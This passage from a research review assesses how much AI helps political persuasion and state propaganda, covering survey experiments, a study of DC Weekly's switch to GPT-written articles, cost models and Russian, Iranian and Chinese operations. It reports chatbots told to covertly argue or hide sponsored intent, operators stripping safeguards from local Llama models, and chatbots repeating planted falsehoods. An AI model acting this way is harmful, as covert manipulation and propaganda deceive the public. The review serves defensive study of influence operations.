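People who come to believe a claim may not share it, though, and covert campaigns rely partly on readers to spread their material. In one of their four experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour rose by just under nine percentage points, and after Gemini by four. None of these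 increases was statistically clear. After a model argued against the theory, that proportion fell by 24 points. Participants never posted anything, but the gap suggests that people hesitate to publicly endorse a claim they have recently come to believe.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on British policy, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

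In the earlier British study, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Together, the two follow-ups suggest that the effect falls steeply in the first weeks but a small part of it lasts. This is relevant to Stafford's doubt about the GPT-3 experiment, because having just read a claim cannot explain a difference ten months later, so some of the immediate shift in these conversations was real.

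Nobody has shown that the effects of articles fade at the same rate as those of conversations. If they do, a message that moved readers by seven points would have an effect of about one point after most of a year. A campaign could publish again, but repetition does not always help. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less persuasive over repeated interactions with the same quiz-takers, while human persuaders did not.

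### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments used forced exposure. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, mostly avoided it. He gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

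Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a bell curve, the open conversation would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 64% of it, and the covert campaign would move them to just above 51%. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the open conversation's effect was equivalent to a shift of 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign's to 1 point. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot in ordinary use can't make people sit through an argument.

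The tenfold gap has several possible causes. The covert chatbot had to be subtle and wait for the subject to come up, which may have happened rarely. Real covert persuasion has the same limits, so they support Kalla's conclusion. The gap may also be wider because the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Even if only 40% of the open conversation's effect had survived, it would still have been about four times the covert chatbot's effect.

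Persuasion can work even when it is hidden. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had participants choose an e-book with a chatbot's help. When the researchers told the chatbot to push sponsored titles, 61.2% of people picked one, far more than when the titles were only placed prominently. Only 17.9% noticed any persuasion, and that fell to 9.5% when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. These shoppers had come for advice and probably cared little which book they took, whereas Kalla's participants already held a view on the policy and his chatbot argued against it.

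Kalla's 0.034 is therefore not an estimate of the effect of propaganda articles. Readers can see an article's subject in its headline, and those who open it have at least some interest.

### Why exposure can matter more than persuasiveness

In *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness* (2025), Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics argues, as Hackenburg and colleagues summarise it, that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each person. The total effect depends on both, so audience size usually determines which content has the larger effect. In the conversations on British policy, AI was less than three times as persuasive as a randomly recruited person, whereas one online post can easily have a thousand times the audience of another.

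Few people volunteer to have a machine persuade them about politics. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in the journal *Science*, reports that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. Reading an article is less demanding than a 14-minute conversation, but the article competes for attention with everything else on the screen.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now. This is weaker evidence than the field experiment, because successful covert persuasion might be hard to see. Still, a shortage of attention would explain the lack of visible effects without casting doubt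 on the experiments.

Campaign costs support that explanation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers getting someone's attention harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. AI makes the argument almost free, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half, presumably because the campaign still has to pay for an audience.

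## What state operators gain from AI-written propaganda

*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and three colleagues at Clemson University, is the closest look at what a state operator gains from AI. It examines the September 2023 switch to AI by DC Weekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet.

### A Russian-linked website switches to AI

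DC Weekly ran on an off-the-shelf publishing template and credited its articles to invented journalists. It helped plant more than a dozen false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it. Its operators used AI mainly to write the rest of the site, whose main purpose was to make visitors who followed a link to a planted story think they had reached a real newspaper.

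Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hard-right American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and changed little except the name of the source. After that, new articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere that day, but searches for their sentences found no match. The operators also failed to delete some text that the model had added. One article from 20 September stated that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Other leftover text included parts of the prompts, such as a request to favour Republicans, and scores for how important a story was. The operators were apparently using AI to choose articles as well as to rewrite them.

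Wack and colleagues had saved the site's archive before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November and found that daily output rose 2.4-fold after the switch. The site had published much less than usual in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid inflating the increase. But the lull suggests that the operators were already reorganising, and new staff or money could have arrived along with the AI.

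Having more source material is a likelier explanation for the increase than saved writing time, because copying an article takes only seconds. The operators had relied on a few partisan outlets, which publish a limited number of stories a day. With AI, they could translate Russian state media into English and give Fox News reports the slant they wanted. They changed sources at the same time as they adopted AI, so the change may be part of how AI helped. But they could have copied from more outlets without AI, and evidence from a single site can't separate the two explanations.

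The evidence for a wider range of topics is weaker than it looks. Wack and colleagues used software to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy, which is zero when an article sticks to one topic and rises as it spreads over more. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. For an article with just two topics, that is roughly a change from a 92–8 split to an 83–17 split. But entropy measures how mixed each article is, so a site that covered 28 topics, one per article, would score zero. The new sources are better evidence of range. A separate analysis found more about guns, crime and international news in October than in June, and less about American domestic news, but that is a change of emphasis rather than a wider range.

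The researchers tested whether quality had declined by drawing 10 articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveying 880 Americans. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their thesis statements. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

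The credibility result is fairly precise. The published p-value (0.513) implies a margin of error of about 0.036, so the true difference is unlikely to be more than 0.05, or a fifth of a point on the five-point scale respondents used. The persuasion result is less certain. If two groups of 440 people each gave one yes-or-no answer, the margin of error on the difference between them would be up to 6.6 percentage points, more than the 3.9-point gap that Goldstein and colleagues found between GPT-3's articles and real propaganda. A five-point scale can detect smaller differences, but the survey could still have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness. Ten articles per period is also a small sample, and all of them came from the backdrop, so the survey did not measure how well the yacht story worked.

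### More articles, but not necessarily more readers

Suppose a campaign switches to AI-written articles that have 83% of the effect of its old ones, as GPT-3's did compared with real Russian and Iranian propaganda. Suppose it also publishes 2.4 times as many, as DC Weekly did. The total effect would nearly double (2.4 × 0.83 ≈ 2.0) if each article attracted as many readers as before, but would fall by 17% if the same readership were spread over more articles.

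The table shows the total effect after the switch, where 1.0 means no change. The last column assumes that using AI does not reduce persuasiveness, which is compatible with the DC Weekly survey.

| Total readership after the switch | AI text has 83% of the old effect | AI text has the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Up 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Up 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Up 140%, in line with output | 2.0 | 2.4 |

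A 20% rise in total readership is enough to make up for the weaker text, so the average article could lose half its readers without reducing the campaign's overall effect. The example favors the campaign by counting every reading equally, although a second article probably has less effect on someone who already accepts the claim. Wack and colleagues counted articles rather than readers, so their study doesn't show where DC Weekly would fall in the table.

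Evidence from 2016 suggests that posting more propaganda does not necessarily bring more readers. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that had appeared in their feeds. About 70% of exposures to the Russian posts were concentrated among 1% of users, and 1% of the agency's accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content that users could have seen. Most of the agency's accounts reached almost no one, so more posts from them would have made little difference.

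In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. Strong Republicans saw roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes. Their central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 towards him. The study did not assign exposure at random, so it can't establish cause, and it covered only one platform. The researchers also caution that the wider Russian campaign could have affected the election, or Americans' faith in it, in other ways.

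### What AI saves

The savings on production are easier to demonstrate. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates from reported wages and quotas at Russian operations that a human-written social media post cost $0.44 on average. In Musser's model, an operator who uses AI pays people to review AI drafts rather than write posts themselves.

The cost then depends mostly on how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post (α) and on the share of drafts that are usable (p). Running the language model costs so little that each usable post costs roughly 1 ÷ (α × p) as much as a handwritten one. If reviewing is five times faster and half the drafts are usable, the cost falls to 40%. Musser had little evidence on α, so he tried values from 2 to 10. On average, AI began to save money once about 25% of drafts were usable. At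 75%, it saved more than $3 million over ten million posts, and a highly reliable model could cut the cost of text by up to 70%.

Those estimates date from 2023, but even GPT-3 seems to have been well past the break-even point, where using a model starts to save money. In the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, 16 of its 18 unedited articles (89%) made the intended claim. Articles are harder to check than posts, which raises the break-even point, but 89% still seems to be well above it.

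The savings are modest for a government. Musser estimates that Twitter's public records of state-linked activity between 2018 and 2021 contain about five million Russian posts. At 30 cents a post, AI would have saved $1.5 million. By comparison, one press estimate put the Internet Research Agency's budget for 2014 alone at $10 million. The records miss much of what Russia posted, so the real saving would have been larger. But Musser's model leaves out the cost of running fake accounts and finding an audience, which he thinks may exceed the cost of the text.

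DC Weekly's operators cannot have switched to AI to save money on writing, because they had been copying articles for free. AI gave them text that a search engine could not trace to its source, with the political slant they chose. Musser likewise counts varied wording in posts as an improvement in quality that his cost figures do not include.

### What operators were doing by 2026

After the BBC report, the people behind DC Weekly quickly set up similar sites. Researchers use the name Storm-1516 for the campaign that planted the yacht story and CopyCop for its network of websites. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles that 84 CopyCop sites published between December 2024 and December 2025. Many of the sites imitated real newspapers and broadcasters.

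Icard and colleagues found that operators were still making DC Weekly's mistake of publishing leftover instructions or other stray output from a model, which appeared on 50 of the 84 sites. They flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the collection, but they used a single AI model to find them and did not check its accuracy against human judgements. One article ended with a ten-point checklist in which the model confirmed that it had condemned the French and Ukrainian presidents, praised Vladimir Putin and removed references to other media.

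The text was also not especially varied. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in a sample of the mainstream French press. Quotations appeared in 11% of sentences, against 32% in the mainstream sample. AI makes it easy to vary and polish text, but these operators often did neither. The study did not measure how many people read the articles or what they thought of them.

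Insikt Group, a team of security analysts, concluded that the operators ran modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own machines, with the safeguards removed. Later tests by Icard and colleagues support this and suggest that the operators may also have used models from the French company Mistral. AI companies can't monitor or cut off a model that runs on someone else's computer. Musser estimated that if a free model worked 90% as well as a commercial one, even ideal monitoring by the commercial provider would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

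AI companies see only the operators who use their services, and they report that those operators have little reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models, some run by states and others by private firms or political groups. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The clearest case of high output with few readers was a commercial network run by a French advertising agency, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites and promoted them with more than 300 accounts on X. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the network. It placed the network in the second-lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

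Propaganda spread most widely where operators already had an audience. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material for a local FM station, which already had listeners and broadcast the material daily. Anthropic rated that campaign Category Four.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank with an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting it. For the think tank's website, they mostly relied on the older method of copying other people's work, which accounted for 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked. Typical posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

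These reports probably understate what such campaigns can achieve. Anthropic shut down several before they could build an audience, which explains some of the low engagement. The reports also don't cover campaigns that run their own models, and one of these, Storm-1516, has had far more success. Maitland and Lee (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, write that Storm-1516's claims often reach millions of views. In the first quarter of 2026 it produced fake stories at twice the rate of a year earlier, according to Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet. Meduza also reports a Ukrainian intelligence claim that a unit of Russian military intelligence paid for the campaign's AI tools.

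Even so, AI-written text does not explain Storm-1516's audience. Darren Linvill, one of the DC Weekly researchers, says in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), that the campaign makes up stories and usually spreads them through social media influencers, much as a marketing company would.

### Changing the subject instead of minds

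All of this assumes that an operator wants to persuade. Linvill and Patrick Warren, another of the DC Weekly researchers, think Storm-1516 mainly wants to change what people talk about. With colleagues, they followed 11 of its false stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance, including ones about a villa in Egypt and his wife's Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could track that story by counting the posts on X that contained both words and comparing them with all posts about him. Jackson and Hendrix report that, on average, a story accounted for about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

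That is a large share for an invented story, and it measures real reach, which the survey experiments do not. But someone who posts to mock or debunk the Cartier story uses the same words as someone who believes it. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which are likely to be the ones that spread. On the first point, Linvill responds that belief may not be necessary, because politicians who see a subject everywhere may assume that voters care about it.

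Other operators may want to flood a debate with articles so that people struggle to find reliable information or give up looking. Wack and colleagues note that these articles need not be credible. For such operators, the 83% in the worked example would hardly matter, and a 2.4-fold rise in output would itself be a gain. But people have to encounter the articles, and nearly 9,000 of them on websites with no visitors would not make reliable information harder to find.

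Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, analysed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found that they used AI to seem more human, add pictures and translate posts, rather than to post in bulk. Cyber Security News reports that the pro-Russian accounts now post in a median of six languages, up from two, but most still attract little attention.

One newer use of AI, automating the work around the text, could weaken the limit that readership places on what operators gain. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to open fake accounts and coordinate their posts. This reduces costs that Musser's model left out. However, the campaigns were crude, and cheaper accounts still need followers.

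The second is that chatbots can repeat propaganda to their users. In October 2026, a fake video with links to Russia accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A planted article that nobody visits could also reach the public if a chatbot draws on it. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports concern that foreign rivals might try to influence chatbots' answers. If that works at scale, producing propaganda in large volumes could be much more useful than the 2016 evidence implies.

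### Whether the gains call for urgent action

Wack and colleagues call for immediate action against AI-assisted propaganda, including better ways to stop operators from misusing open models. Their evidence is that the operator of the site DC Weekly published far more after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of quality, and resumed work soon after being exposed. This is a good reason to invest in detection now, because the traceable copying that once gave such sites away is disappearing. But it doesn't show that DC Weekly influenced more people after the switch. Restricting open models would also be difficult in practice, because operators can keep using the ones they have already downloaded.

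Goldstein, whose experiment produced the 83% figure, has warned against assuming that a campaign works because it uses AI. The French advertising agency's 8,913 articles support his warning. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they affect public opinion remains an open question.

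The evidence fits DiResta's view best, with one qualification about quality. Operators can now produce fluent, varied text in any major language for very little money, but the French CopyCop articles suggest that many settle for lower-quality text. The disagreement over urgency depends largely on how many people read the propaganda, and the most useful missing evidence is visitor numbers for a site like DC Weekly before and after it switched to AI.
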